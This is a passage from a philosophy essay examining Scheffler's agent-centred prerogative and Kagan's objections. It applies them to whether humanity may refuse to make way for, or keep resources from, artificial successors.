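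According to Lazar, Kagan replied that this only restates the intuition that people have such options. Kagan seems to be right about Slote's definition. If moral autonomy consists in having several permissible options, it can't explain why we have them. Slote could say that it is good for people to have moral autonomy, but it might be good for us to have many things that we don't have.

Seana Shiffrin defended Slote in 1991. The idea is more convincing when it applies to large decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two careers that would be equally good for you, one of which would benefit other people slightly more. You may still be free to choose the one that benefits them less, because the main course of your life is up to you. This reason does more than rename the permission, since we can say what it is to direct your own life, and why people value it,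 without mentioning what morality permits.

A consequentialist can value autonomy too. She can count a self-directed life as better than one planned by others, and can oppose any law that tells people which career to follow. She will still say that you ought to choose the career open to you that does the most good. You would be directing your life in the sense that nobody forced you, just as you do when you keep a difficult promise. Deriving a prerogative from autonomy requires the further claim that your authority over your life includes the authority to do less good than you could. People who already believe in a prerogative will find that claim natural, but a consequentialist has no obvious reason to accept it.

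### Persons as more than places where value occurs

*Non-consequentialism, the person as an end-in-itself, and the significance of status* (Kamm 1992) connects the option not to maximise the good with the moral status of persons as ends in themselves. If your life always had to serve the greater good, you would seem to matter only as a means to it.

According to Lazar, Kagan replies to Kamm that there is more than one way to have a high status. On Kamm's view, other people may not use you for the greater good, while on Kagan's, your needs can give them reasons to make sacrifices for you. Kagan asks why the first privilege should be better than the second.

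Lazar thinks that a person's well-being matters, so it can affect what other people must do. But he thinks the person also matters unconditionally, meaning that how they matter doesn't depend only on how much well-being they stand to gain or lose. If you had to accept a loss of X units whenever someone else would gain X+1, you would be what Lazar calls a mere site for the realisation of value, counting only for what you add to the total. He argues that you are more than that, so you may sometimes refuse the loss.

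This passes the three tests. You have to rescue other people when it is easy, because their well-being matters. But you needn't always promote your own interests, because you matter independently of them. Lazar imagines two people crossing a desert with one last drink of water. The bigger and thirstier one may give it to the other, even though it would do him more good. The optimal act is the selfish one, so Lazar thinks a good defence should allow some sacrifices that make the outcome worse.

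Lazar concedes that his account of status isn't much deeper than the permission he wants to explain. He denies that it merely restates the permission, because it also supports restrictions on harming one person to give another a slightly larger benefit, and explains why a gain to you doesn't simply make up for a loss to me. Someone could believe in a prerogative without believing either of these things. This answers that charge well but, as Lazar recognises, gives a consequentialist no reason to accept the account. A consequentialist can care about each person separately and grieve over every loss. Lazar replies that a ranger should also regret culling some kangaroos to save the rest from starvation, yet may still do it. Humans are different, in his view, because nobody may treat them this way, however much they regret it, but the consequentialist disputes this claim.

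One could also accept that people aren't mere sites and still reject the prerogative. Perhaps we respect people's status well enough if we never harm them for the greater good, even if each of us has a duty to make sacrifices for it. Lazar thinks this position is unstable, because if you had a duty to make a sacrifice, other people would normally be allowed to make you do it, for example through taxes, and you would be a mere site after all. He accepts that nobody may enforce some duties, such as a father's duty to love his children, but thinks each of these exceptions has a special explanation. Kagan had argued against Heyd that a sacrifice can be your duty even when nobody may impose it on you. The argument from status works only if Kagan is wrong about this in most cases.

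### Does the permission need a deeper reason?

Perhaps it was a mistake to look for a deeper justification. McNaughton and Rawling argue in *Deontology* that every moral theory has to start somewhere. Consequentialists can't derive the claim that human welfare is good from anything more basic, and they don't think they need to. McNaughton and Rawling think that reasons of friendship are basic in the same way, and that we explain them by showing how they fit into a well-developed account of morality as a whole. They also think we each have a special reason to care about our own pain, just because it is ours, and that a morality without this reason would ignore the fact that my life is, in a sense, all I have. A person therefore needn't bear a disproportionately heavy burden, though she deserves praise if she does. This works like Hurka and Shubert's permissive factor, so it passes the tests.

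Kagan dislikes appeals to what we find obvious. He complains that most moral philosophers introduce the permission without defending it, and he wants us to go beyond "mere intuition mongering". He could add that the burden of proof falls on defenders of the permission. If the drowning child shows that everyone always has some reason to do good, both sides start from that reason, and only the defenders add something that can defeat it.

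McNaughton and Rawling deny that there is a standing reason to do good, and say instead that there is a duty to be beneficent on occasion. Even a standing reason wouldn't by itself establish a duty to do as much good as possible, and that duty is hard to support with examples. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, saving the drowning child only dirties your clothes. To support a duty to maximise, we would need a case in which nearly everyone agreed that you must give up something like both your legs to save the child, and there doesn't seem to be one.

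So consequentialists can't claim that their principle is common ground and the permission an optional addition. But the permission has a weakness: unlike the claim that welfare is good, it benefits whoever invokes it. The encyclopedia mentions a suspicion that people who defend it may just want to keep their privileged position. Humans would attract the same suspicion if they declared it a basic moral truth that they needn't make room for anyone better off. The suspicion doesn't prove them wrong, and people who are already confident of the permission may reasonably go on believing in it. But they can't expect it to persuade someone who honestly doubts whether humanity may refuse.

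### Refusing replacement and agreeing to it

Suppose a couple can raise either a human child or an artificial one, and the artificial child would be better overall, even after counting the couple's disappointment. If Heyd is right that the two kinds of reason can't be compared, they may have either child. But on his view, humans could also keep successors out of an uninhabited desert if someone had plans for it, however trivial. On Nagel's account, the couple may have the human child if their longing for one outweighs the impartial reasons, but then it is unclear how they could also be free to choose the artificial one.

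Parfit's account would have a stranger result. If the artificial child were only slightly better for the world, the couple might have to have the human child. If it were enormously better, they would have to have the artificial one. They could choose only if the difference were somewhere in between.

Portmore could let a couple choose between a human child and an artificial one whenever their reasons overall favoured the human child and their moral reasons favoured the artificial one. A couple who wanted two children could even balance these reasons by raising one of each. The last human generation couldn't do this, because if it grew old without human children, it would have no later chance to make up for it. Portmore's example of the father and daughter also suggests that the couple might have a moral reason to prefer their own kind. If that reason were strong enough, the human child would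 rank first both morally and overall, and making way for the artificial one would be wrong. But a father's relationship with his daughter is very different from anyone's relationship with humans who haven't been born.

If the factor is purely permissive, the couple may have either child unless the artificial child's advantage is too many times greater than what they would lose. Muñoz's case of the collapsing building suggests a further condition. Suppose the couple decide to have an artificial child and can choose between two designs that are equally easy to raise, one of which would have a much happier life. It would be wrong to pick the less happy one, even though they had no duty to have an artificial child at all.

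Autonomy suits the couple's case particularly well, because few decisions shape a life as much as whom to raise. It gives some content to the right to reproductive autonomy that Shiller mentions in passing. It could also protect the couple even if Shiller is right that replacement would involve only a small sacrifice, because it protects their say over their own lives. It would do less for humans in the keeping case, because holding on to a power station that you hardly use isn't part of directing your life in the way that deciding whether to have a child is.

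Lazar's argument from status offers humanity limited protection. It guarantees that humans may refuse some sacrifices that would do others slightly more good, but leaves open whether they may refuse when others would gain far more, as Shiller's successors would. Lazar also thinks that moral status most likely depends on the capacity for reason, so successors who already existed and could reason would matter unconditionally too. His claim that other people could normally enforce a duty to make such sacrifices is doubtful when the duty concerns children. Someone might believe that a couple ought to adopt instead of conceiving and still be horrified if the police forced them to.

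On Lazar's view the couple could also choose to make way, unless perhaps they would be abasing themselves by doing so. He allows that it may be wrong to abase yourself, for example by selling yourself into slavery, because you owe yourself the respect that you owe to others. A generation that raised artificial children out of love for them would not be abasing itself, but one that raised them because it thought humans were worthless might be.

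People who regard giving way as a betrayal of humanity will want to say that the couple would do wrong to choose the artificial child. A prerogative that passes Kagan's third test can't support this claim, because it permits people to refuse the sacrifice but also leaves them free to make it. To defend the claim, these critics would have to show that the couple have a duty to continue the human race, and such a duty would apply even to a couple who had never wanted a human child.

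## Kagan's argument that permission to refuse is also permission to harm

Even if someone met Kagan's demand for a reason and established that people have a prerogative, he would still object to what it allows. He argues that if the size of your own loss can entitle you to let other people suffer, it can also entitle you to make them suffer.

### The rich uncle

Suppose you will inherit $10,000 when your rich uncle dies. Under Scheffler's rule, whether you may kill him for the money depends on how the loss of his life compares with your loss of $10,000 if you don't. If M is 1, you may not kill him. But as M increases, your $10,000 counts for more, and eventually for as much as his life.

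Kagan anticipates the reply that no sensible M is that large. Most of us believe that we don't have to spend $10,000 to save a stranger's life. For the rule to agree, M must be at least the ratio of the stranger's loss from dying to your loss from spending the money. With any M that large, the rule also permits you to kill your uncle.

The argument has six premises:

1. You may do the act you prefer unless an act with a better outcome would spare others a loss more than M times as great as your own.
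2. M is large enough that you need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life.
3. Going without a $10,000 inheritance is as great a loss to you as paying out $10,000.
4. Your uncle's death is as great a loss to others as the stranger's.
5. It makes no difference whether you cause a loss or fail to prevent it.
6. No restriction forbids you to kill your uncle.

It follows that you may kill him. Nearly everyone is certain that you may not, so at least one of the premises must be false.

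Kagan's account of cost makes it natural to treat the two losses as equal, even though people usually mind losing money more than not getting it. In *The Appeal to Cost* (1989), a chapter of *The Limits of Morality*, he suggests that a cost to you is a loss in your ability to promote your various interests. Either way, you end up with $10,000 less to spend on whatever you care about.

Scheffler calls the troublesome feature of his rule the symmetry condition. If you may allow a harm of a certain size to avoid a certain loss, then, other things being equal, you may also inflict a harm of that size to avoid the same loss. If your rule depends only on how much each person gains or loses, you are committed to this condition even if you accept that killing and letting die differ in many ways.

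Scheffler points out that Kagan's two cases don't quite match. One involves a killing and the other an unspecified kind of death, and people may feel differently about an uncle and a stranger. The example is less forceful if the second case is whether to pay $10,000 to stop somebody else from murdering your uncle, since many people would say that you have to pay. But Scheffler is willing to assume that Kagan could have found a matching pair, and one is easy to invent. Suppose that a stranger has left you $10,000 in his will because he mistook you for someone else, and that for the same sum you could stop a murderer from killing another stranger. If you may keep your money rather than save the second stranger, the symmetry condition lets you kill the first for the inheritance.

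Scheffler accepts that the same objection could be made equally well against the lies and thefts that his rule seems to allow, not just the killing. If the rule lets humans kill successors for some gain, it will also let them cheat successors for the same gain, provided that the successors lose no more than they would by being killed.

Frances Kamm also made the objection in 1985, Larry Alexander endorsed Kagan's version in 1987, and David Schmidtz raised the objection in a 1990 review of Scheffler's book. Some of Scheffler's critics thought it supported ordinary morality, which has restrictions as well as a prerogative. Others took it as a reason not to depart from consequentialism at all.

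### Too much or too little

Scheffler can't simply choose a small M, because he wanted to avoid the extreme demands of consequentialism. If M is too small to let you kill your uncle, you also have to give up $10,000 whenever that would save a stranger's life, and another $10,000 for the next stranger, unless your losses have by then become more serious. If M is large enough to spare you these sacrifices, you may also kill for money.

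The same thing happens with successors. Suppose they already exist and need electricity to stay alive. In the keeping case, humans own a dam worth 10 units of well-being to them. If they keep it, some successors will die for lack of power and lose 400 units in total. Humans may keep the dam only if the 10 units they would lose by giving it up, multiplied by M, come to at least 400, so M must be at least 40.

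In the seizing case, the successors own the dam, and humans can get it by destroying them. The successors would again lose 400. Humans would gain 10, which they forgo if they leave the successors in peace. Humans may attack if 10 times M is at least 400, so M must again be at least 40.

If M is 39, humans must hand over their own dam and must not attack the successors for theirs. If M is 40, humans may keep their own dam and may also kill to take the successors' dam. Most people who think humanity may refuse would want humans to be allowed to keep what they have but not to attack the successors, and no value of M gives that result. If the successors stood to lose more than 400, humans would need a larger M to refuse, but any M that let them refuse would also let them kill.

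Letting M vary with the size of the sacrifice wouldn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes views of this kind. You might be allowed to count your own loss five times if it were only a headache, but twenty or thirty times if you stood to lose your legs or your life. That may be more plausible than a fixed M, but humans stand to lose 10 in both cases, so M would be the same in both.

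The making-way case is less clear, because nobody yet exists to go without electricity. Suppose humans would lose 10 by making way, and the successors who could then exist would have lives worth 400. If never existing is a loss of 400 to them, humans again need an M of 40 to refuse. A couple who used that M to justify having a human child would be relying on a rule that also lets humans destroy existing successors for similar stakes. Shiller finds it hard to distinguish failing to benefit future generations from harming them, so he could make this argument.

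But perhaps someone who never exists loses nothing. If so, Scheffler's rule allows humans to refuse to create successors however small M is, and they could refuse to make way without also acquiring permission to kill. This permission would depend on a view about what counts as a loss, however, rather than on the extra weight that a prerogative lets humans give their own interests. It would also not help them in a dispute with successors who already existed.

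### Adding a restriction against harm

The argument so far targets a prerogative with no restriction on harming others. Ordinary morality includes such a restriction, so it lets you keep your $10,000 but forbids you to kill your uncle for his. Kagan agrees that this restriction would block the example. If humans accepted one that also protected successors, M could be 40, and they could keep their own dam without being permitted to kill for another. Kagan's example gives no reason to reject a theory that combines a prerogative with a restriction of this kind.

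Scheffler couldn't accept this solution, because he thinks restrictions are much harder to justify than prerogatives. A restriction on killing can forbid you to kill one innocent person even when doing so is the only way to stop several other people from each killing an innocent person. If such killings are so terrible, Scheffler asks, how can it be rational to forbid the act that would lead to fewer of them?

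Humans have another reason to want a restriction, because a prerogative doesn't protect them in the displacement case. If their dam is worth 10 to them and 400 to successors, and taking it by force would do no other harm, Scheffler's hybrid view allows successors to take it because doing so is optimal. With an M of 40, humans may also destroy the successors to get theirs. Someone who wanted humans and successors to coexist could hardly recommend this view to either.

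In *The Limits of Morality*, Kagan extends the argument to everyone who defends the permission by appealing to the size of the sacrifice. In the central passage, which Sobel quotes in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, Kagan says that this appeal supports permission to do harm as well as permission to allow it. Anyone who wants to permit only the allowing of harm must therefore find "overriding independent reasons why an agent must not do harm". The successors might have a right not to be killed, for example, but defenders of humanity would have to argue for that right separately. They can't derive it from the size of the human sacrifice, which is the same whether humans give up their own dam or forgo somebody else's.

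Sobel finds the same difficulty in Williams's complaint that consequentialism attacks people's integrity. The complaint is persuasive when a project requires only that you leave other people unaided, but not when it requires you to hurt them. If the woman with the wooden boat could finish restoring it only by stripping the timbers from a neighbour's roof, she might care about the boat as much as ever and find it just as hard to give up, but hardly anyone would think that this entitled her to the timbers.

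Perhaps whatever justifies a prerogative also justifies a restriction. Lichtenberg argues that the two are hard to separate. If a moral theory should reflect people's special concern for their own projects, one could argue with equal force that it should reflect their responsibility for their own conduct, and so prohibit certain acts. If you may take your projects more seriously than an impartial spectator would, she asks, why not your moral purity too?

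Lichtenberg's question, as she puts it, supports only a permission to keep your hands clean. A nephew who didn't mind dirty hands would still be permitted to kill his uncle. To show that he must not, she would need the argument about responsibility, which someone who accepts a prerogative can reject. She ends up agreeing with Scheffler that you may do an awful thing when it is the only way to prevent more awful things.

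*Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005) tries to get from prerogatives to restrictions in a different way, in defending the restrictions that the philosopher Robert Nozick relied on. It starts with each person's prerogative not to sacrifice herself for the best overall outcome, then argues that other people may not suppress her exercise of it, even for the overall good. If successors have prerogatives too, this would protect them from humans who wanted their dam, and humans from successors who wanted theirs.

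This step also needs an argument. In musical chairs, you may sit on the last chair, but another player does nothing wrong by getting there first. To rule out seizing, one has to explain how a life or a dam differs from a chair in a game.

### Whose losses count?

Kagan lets defenders of a prerogative start from the complaint that consequentialism demands too much, then argues that this commits them to more than they want to accept. Sobel thinks the complaint itself is flawed. In his example, Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of them. The outcome would be better if Joe gave her a kidney, so consequentialism requires him to give it, and many people think this is too much to ask.

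But if morality lets Joe keep both kidneys, Sally loses her life, which is a greater loss than Joe's would have been. It seems she could also complain that this morality asks too much of her. The usual reply is that morality would require Joe's loss but only permit hers. A consequentialist doesn't think this difference matters. Sobel therefore argues that anyone who complains on Joe's behalf has already rejected consequentialism for some other reason. They are assuming something like the view that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so the complaint can't give them a reason to believe that view. Sobel isn't arguing that consequentialism is true, but he thinks that if we should reject it, we should do so on other grounds.

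Ordinary morality can also require a great sacrifice of Sally. She must not kidnap Joe and take his kidney, even though she will die without one. Few people who sympathise with Joe think this prohibition is too demanding, so their objection on Joe's behalf can't simply be to the size of the sacrifice.

One might object that the main problem with consequentialism is that its demands never stop. A single sacrifice might be reasonable, but people need some time off from morality. Sobel replies that people whom nobody helps get no time off either if famine or disease has taken over their lives.

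Kagan compares killing with failing to save, and points out that avoiding either can require an equal sacrifice from the same person. Sobel compares the losses of two people when one fails to help the other. His question therefore arises in the keeping case even if nobody has considered attacking the successors. Humans may protest that a loss of 10 is too much to ask of them, but the successors can answer that they are being asked to bear a loss of 400. Sobel's question is harder to ask in the making-way case, where no successor yet exists to complain, and he sets aside choices that affect how many people there will be.

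The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disputes Sobel's claim about doing and allowing. Suppose that you can save your own life only by killing an innocent person. A duty not to kill is then extremely demanding, even though it requires you only to allow your own death, not to cause it. According to the encyclopedia, a duty is demanding because of its effects on the person who has it. Joe's permission to keep his kidney imposes no duty on Sally, so her death doesn't make the permission demanding. The encyclopedia adds that Ross's theory is open to the complaint that it demands too much, but not to the complaint that it permits too much.

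This is a good reason to keep the two complaints apart. It doesn't fully answer Sobel, who can still ask why a loss should matter more when it falls on the person who has the duty. According to the encyclopedia, counting Sally's loss in the same way as Joe's would lead to something like consequentialism, but a consequentialist won't see that as an objection. So humans can't justify keeping the dam just by citing the size of their loss. They need to explain why a loss that morality would require them to bear matters more than a loss forty times as great that it would let the successors suffer. Moral autonomy and the status of persons are at least attempts to explain this.

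### Where one can resist the argument

Someone who doesn't accept that the permission to keep $10,000 brings with it an unacceptable permission to kill can deny one of the following claims:

- **You need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger.** Consequentialists deny this, and would make humans hand over the dam.
- **Not killing costs you as much as preventing a death.** Scheffler answers that it usually costs much less.
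- **Killing for gain is no worse for everyone else than letting someone die.** Scheffler disagrees, because a general practice of killing for gain would be catastrophic.
- **A prerogative takes account only of the size of gains and losses.** Scheffler suggests one that never covers inflicting harm unless the harmful act is optimal.
- **The permission depends on how much you would lose.** It might depend instead on your rights over your body and property.
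- **There is no restriction against harming people.** Ordinary morality has one, though its defenders must give a reason for it.
- **You may never harm others for your own gain.** One could accept that you sometimes may, within limits.

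## Scheffler's answers: unequal costs, general practice and a ban on harm

Scheffler answered Kagan in *Prerogatives Without Restrictions*, which he published in 1992 and revised for the 1994 edition of his book. His original prerogative, which he calls the pure-cost version, depends only on the size of gains and losses. He first argues that it permits much less killing than Kagan thinks. He then proposes replacing it with a no-harm version, which never permits harming people for your own ends.

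### What killing costs the killer

Kagan treats paying out $10,000 and going without a $10,000 inheritance as equal losses. Scheffler replies that the losses involve more than money. People usually mind giving up something they have more than they mind doing without something they never had. More importantly, the nephew's inheritance would come with fear, shame and self-loathing, the risk of prison and of losing the people he loves, and perhaps a character so distorted that he can no longer live well. Someone who keeps his savings instead of rescuing a stranger may feel guilty, but he risks hardly any of this. Scheffler thinks the nephew is arguably better off without the money.

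Scheffler had made a related point in 1982, that you can do almost anything you like while refraining from harm, but preventing harm takes time and money. It is easy not to post poisoned food to people in a distant country, and very expensive to keep them all from starving. Mulgan (1994), whose doctoral thesis *The Demands of Consequentialism* answers Scheffler reply by reply, agrees that this is true in many cases. But sometimes harming a person is the only way to gain options you would otherwise lack, as it is for the nephew in Kagan's example.

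The appeal to guilt and punishment does better, as the example of the dam shows. Humans would lose 10 by giving up their own dam, the successors would lose 400 without it, and M is 40. Suppose that humans who destroyed successors to get a dam would lose 3 through remorse and fear. They would then gain only 7, which counts as 280, so they may not attack. Their loss from giving up their own dam would still be 10, which counts as 400, so they may keep it. Any M from 40 to 57 gives this result, but no M would do so without the remorse and fear.

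But the result depends on the stakes. With the same M and the same remorse, the rule would still permit humans to kill a smaller group of successors who stood to lose 280 or less. Humans would have nothing to gain by attacking only if the penalties came to at least 10, and then no M, however large, would permit it. Scheffler therefore needs the penalties to cancel the whole gain, which they may do for $10,000 but not for every prize. Mulgan similarly argues that unless remorse is always overpowering, the rule will permit some people to kill relatives for profit, and it will permit more killings of strangers, for whom most people feel less.

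### People without scruples

Scheffler considers two extreme kinds of person who feel the same about killing and letting die. If both would horrify you, it is in your interest to save the stranger and to spare your uncle, and the hybrid view can plausibly require you to do both. If neither would bother you, you stand to gain $10,000 either way, so a rule that lets you keep your savings also lets you kill for your inheritance. The hybrid view then seems to reward psychopaths, since it forbids killing only for people who would suffer from doing it.

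The objection can go further, since most people may feel worse about killing than about letting die only because they grew up with a morality that treats killing as worse. The hybrid view has no such principle, so if everyone came to accept it, the difference in feeling might fade. The view could then no longer permit ordinary people to let strangers die without also permitting them to kill.

Scheffler answers that the feelings may well come first, and that ordinary morality may appeal to us partly because it fits them. He also points out that a killer with no conscience can still go to prison. And he says that having no qualms about a killing doesn't mean it is in your interest.

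Mulgan finds this last claim puzzling. It could mean that people who kill without qualms are psychologically unhealthy. But then the harm to them lies in being that sort of person, which they already are, so they might as well kill for the money. Or it could mean that killing is bad for the killer in itself, whatever the killer feels. Mulgan asks why we shouldn't then forbid killing because it is bad, without appealing to the killer's interests. He also objects that even if the reply gave the right verdicts, it would give them for the wrong reason, since the main reason not to kill your uncle would be that it would be bad for you.

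The uncle's death is also a loss to others, as Scheffler could point out, but it would count just as much if the nephew merely let him die. If the losses to everyone else are the same, the pure-cost version can distinguish killing from letting die only by what each costs the nephew.

With successors, that cost might be small. Guilt about a killing depends largely on seeing the victim as someone, and a person could accept in theory that a building full of computers was conscious and still feel very little about shutting it down. Prison and disgrace depend on human laws and opinion, and if the whole species took part, hardly anyone would be left to disapprove. The difference between losing a thing and never having it might also disappear. Mulgan imagines an heir who has always expected to receive an inheritance honestly until a sudden change in the law leaves murder as the only way to get it.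 Humans who had built a dam and thought of it as theirs until the successors acquired it might miss it as much as the heir would miss the inheritance.

So successors would have the least protection where humans felt the least for them. Imagine two groups with equally good lives, one with faces and voices and the other running on machines in a warehouse. If humans would grieve only for the group with faces, the pure-cost version might forbid humans to kill that group but permit them to kill the other.

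Affection for their successors would also reduce what humans could keep. If watching the successors die for lack of power would make humans 3 worse off, then handing over the dam would leave them only 7 worse off. That loss counts as 280, so they would have to hand it over.

### A general practice of killing for profit

Scheffler thinks Kagan's example is also misleading because it makes killing your uncle seem no worse for everyone else than letting a stranger die. If people routinely pursued projects that required them to kill, life would come close to what the philosopher Thomas Hobbes called a war of all against all. People already keep money that could save strangers, and the results are bad but much less catastrophic. Since the prerogative takes account of everyone's losses, this difference might explain why even a nephew with no conscience is not permitted to kill.

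But the catastrophe would result from the general practice, not from any one killing, and the prerogative applies to acts one at a time. A nephew who secretly poisons his uncle, for example, doesn't start a war of all against all. Scheffler sees the difficulty and considers judging rules instead. A ban on non-optimal harm would pass if its benefits to everyone outweighed what people would lose by having to obey it, with some extra weight for each person's own interests. He finds it plausible that the ban would pass.

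Scheffler admits, though, that he hasn't explained how to balance these considerations when judging rules. Some people might think the considerations support only a rule of thumb, with exceptions for harms whose own consequences are mild. Others might say that the worst harms already fail the test for single acts. Scheffler insists only that the general consequences must somehow reduce the amount of harm a hybrid view permits.

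Mulgan doesn't believe that conclusions about a general practice carry over to a single act. If nearly everyone else goes on refraining from murder, one more murder won't have the results of universal murder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a wider doubt about rule-consequentialism, on which an act is right if it conforms to the rules that would have the best results if most people accepted them. It questions why the rightness of an actual act should depend on what would happen if people accepted rules that they may not in fact accept. Which rules are best might also depend on how many people one imagines accepting them.

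A move to rules could also make the multiplier unnecessary. According to the encyclopedia, a rule-consequentialist can already say that you needn't give your life to save two strangers, because people wouldn't obey a rule requiring it, or would obey it only after an enormous effort to train them. Scheffler could answer that he bases the prerogative on people's special concern for their projects, not on the results of teaching them rules. But then he would need to explain why the results of a general practice should decide what people may do out of that concern.

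If humanity as a whole seized the successors' dam, the act would itself be the general practice, because everyone would have taken part. But the results need not be catastrophic in the way Scheffler has in mind. A war of all against all is terrible largely because people must keep living among others who might kill them. If humans destroyed all the successors at once and never made more, the only damage might be the loss of 400, a loss already weighed in applying the prerogative.

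The reply is stronger if successors appear in many places over many years. Each new group would know what happened to the last and have good reason to arm itself instead of cooperating. A defender of successors could also say that the relevant rule is a wide one, such as allowing the strong to kill the weak for their resources, which would be disastrous among humans too. But a narrower rule would allow humans to destroy successors once. The successors' losses count against that rule, just as they counted against the single act, and with an M of 40 they weren't enough to forbid that act. To rule out the seizure, the defender would have to explain why humans must be guided by the wide rule.

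### A prerogative that never covers harm

Under the no-harm version, you may give your own interests extra weight only if you don't harm others in pursuit of non-optimal ends. The nephew may keep his savings, but he may not kill his uncle, whatever he would feel about it and whatever other people do. Scheffler says the name is too narrow, because he would treat lying and stealing the same way. With an M of 40, humans could therefore keep their own dam, but they couldn't kill the successors to get theirs or cheat them out of it. The pure-cost version couldn't guarantee this combination.

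The ban is weaker than an ordinary restriction, because it never forbids an optimal act. But it can still forbid an act that is better overall than one it permits. Scheffler illustrates this with a man called Edward, whose options we can adapt to the dam case. Suppose humans can keep all the power and let the successors die, or save all the successors by handing over the dam at an extraordinary sacrifice to themselves. They can also destroy a few successors and share enough power to keep the rest alive. The no-harm version permits the first two options but forbids the third, even though the third is better overall than the first.

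The verdict resembles the one about Muñoz's collapsing building, but it needs a different explanation. Humans would lose far more by saving all the successors than by sharing, so sharing must be wrong because of the harm it involves.

In 1982 Scheffler suggested another limit, which could matter if humans made the successors themselves. When you make a promise or voluntarily take on a special obligation, you might ordinarily lose your permission to give your own interests more weight than those of the person you are bound to. You could then break your word for the general good, but not merely for your own. Scheffler includes children among the people to whom we have special obligations. If making a conscious being binds you to it as having a child does, the makers couldn't use an M of 40 to justify denying the successors what they are owed. How much this would restrict humans' permission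 depends on what makers owe. They might, for instance, owe the successors a decent life but not whatever would do them the most good.

### Can one ban harm for gain and nothing more?

The no-harm version was Scheffler's original view, in his 1977 doctoral dissertation, but he gave it up for the pure-cost version because of an objection he then thought decisive. People's special concern for their own projects is a reason to let them give those projects extra weight, but this reason applies equally to harming someone for the sake of a project and to failing to prevent an equal harm. Anyone who wants to ban only the harming needs a further reason. According to the objection, any such reason would show that harming is worse in general, and so would support full restrictions, which forbid even optimal harm. Anyone who rejects full restrictions, as Scheffler does, must therefore reject the no-harm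 version too. Kagan had used an objection of this kind against similar views in his own dissertation, but he left it out of *The Limits of Morality*.

The objection worries Scheffler because he finds full restrictions paradoxical. In *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, he traces the paradox to what he calls maximizing rationality. If you accept a goal, and one option is certain to achieve it better than another, it is rational, other things being equal, to choose the better option. Someone who wants there to be fewer murders, but won't commit one to prevent five, seems to violate this principle. He stresses that people who aren't consequentialists also reason by it all the time. A ban on non-optimal harm avoids the paradox because it always allows you to do what is best.

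By 1992 Scheffler no longer thought the objection decisive, because he could describe two reasons for banning non-optimal harm that wouldn't support full restrictions. One is the argument about general practice. Someone could hold that a ban on harming for gain is worth the sacrifices people make to obey it, and still think that harming is no worse in general than allowing harm.

The other reason, a practical one, is that it is easier to teach people not to harm others than to teach them to prevent harm wherever they can, and easier for them to obey. A ban on harming also fits our natural ideas about what each of us is responsible for. If morality permits some non-optimal acts and forbids others, this is a sensible place to draw the line. But the ease of teaching a rule gives us no reason to think that a harm with the best possible outcome is undesirable.

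Mulgan finds it suspiciously convenient that Scheffler considers these practical advantages only after assuming that people may always do what is best, so that ease of teaching decides only which of the remaining acts to permit. If the advantages are weighty enough to justify the ban, why not consider them earlier, when they might also justify forbidding some optimal harm? The example seems to raise this question, since "don't kill" is easier to teach than "don't kill unless killing would have the best outcome", and people would make fewer mistakes in following it. Scheffler can consistently reply that practical advantages should decide only between acts that are less than the best, but anyone who doubts that people may always do what is best will want an argument for that restriction.

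Mulgan doesn't claim to have proved that no suitable reason exists. Scheffler thinks his examples show that one is possible, which is enough to answer the charge that the no-harm version must collapse into full restrictions, but he doesn't claim to have found one that everybody should accept. He also doesn't argue that we should adopt the no-harm version just because the pure-cost version permits intolerable things. Full restrictions are intuitively attractive too, and he has always asked their defenders for more than intuition. So he allows that the case for the no-harm version may still be open, just as he left open in 1982 why a prerogative shouldn't amount to egoism.

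The ban then looks like an addition to the prerogative instead of a consequence of it. Lazar thinks a defence of the permission to do less than the best is stronger if the permission's limits are built in.

The no-harm version is still much better for the successors. It forbids humans to seize the successors' dam, even if humans would feel nothing and would do it only once. The practical case for the ban is weaker with machines, however. Children learn early what it is to hurt or kill a person, but it is unclear whether pausing a successor and never restarting it, or deleting one of two identical copies, would be killing.

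The line between keeping and seizing could also be unclear. Suppose that the successors have always drawn their power from a dam that humans run, and humans switch off the supply. The no-harm version forbids this if it counts as killing them, but an M of 40 permits it if it counts as no longer helping them. Scheffler concedes in another essay in the book that it is notoriously difficult to draw the distinction between making and allowing so that it covers exactly the acts people want to forbid. Who owns the dam seems relevant, but deciding that would require a theory of property, which neither version of the prerogative contains.

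### Refusing to leave and being removed

Kagan observed in 1984 that Scheffler "readily permits optimal harmings", and the no-harm version still permits them. So in the displacement case, humanity may refuse to step aside, but the successors may remove it by force.

The same goes for the couple who would rather raise a human child than an artificial one. The hybrid view lets them refuse the artificial child, but it also lets an official have them sterilised if that would have the best outcome after counting their misery and the fear of everyone who might be next. So the view lets humanity refuse replacement but has no rule against imposing it by force.

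A harm is optimal only if it has the best outcome of all the available acts, not just a better outcome than doing nothing. If the successors could get as much good with less suffering by buying the dam, building another or waiting for humans to dwindle voluntarily, violence wouldn't be optimal and the no-harm version would forbid it. The pure-cost version might still permit it, because the successors would have a multiplier of their own. If they stood to gain 10 by force, an M of 40 would let them inflict losses of up to 400 on humans.

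But if force is optimal, the no-harm version protects humans less than the pure-cost version does. Suppose the successors try to take the dam by force, and the best outcome is for them to have it. With a pure-cost prerogative and an M of 40, humans may fight for it, and even kill, as long as the successors lose no more than 400 altogether. With a no-harm prerogative they may not, because killing the attackers would be a non-optimal harm. They could still refuse to open the gate, but not shoot whoever broke it down. One could add an exception for self-defence, but people usually justify self-defence by saying that the attacker is doing wrong, and on the hybrid view these attackers aren't.

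Scheffler's account of what makes an outcome best might help humans a little. Lichtenberg notes that Scheffler gives benefits more weight the worse off their recipients are, though he doesn't give the worst off absolute priority. Humans are worse off than thriving successors, so their losses would weigh more. But even if every unit counted double for humans, their loss of the dam would come to 20, against the successors' 400. And successors who were about to die for lack of power might be the worst off.

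*Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* would close the gap by deriving restrictions from the reason for having a prerogative. The argument has some force. If morality makes room for the boat owner's attachment because such attachments are part of being a person, it seems half-hearted to excuse her from selling the boat and then let a stranger take it and sell it for the same good cause. Scheffler could reply that his argument was about what morality may demand of her, and that she can lose the boat to the stranger without ever having had a duty to give it up.

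Scheffler finds some appeal in the idea that an acceptable prerogative might need accompanying restrictions. But he doesn't think one can justify restrictions just by pointing out how bad things look without them, since nobody doubted that restrictions were intuitively attractive. In his view, this only makes it more urgent to explain how they can be rational.

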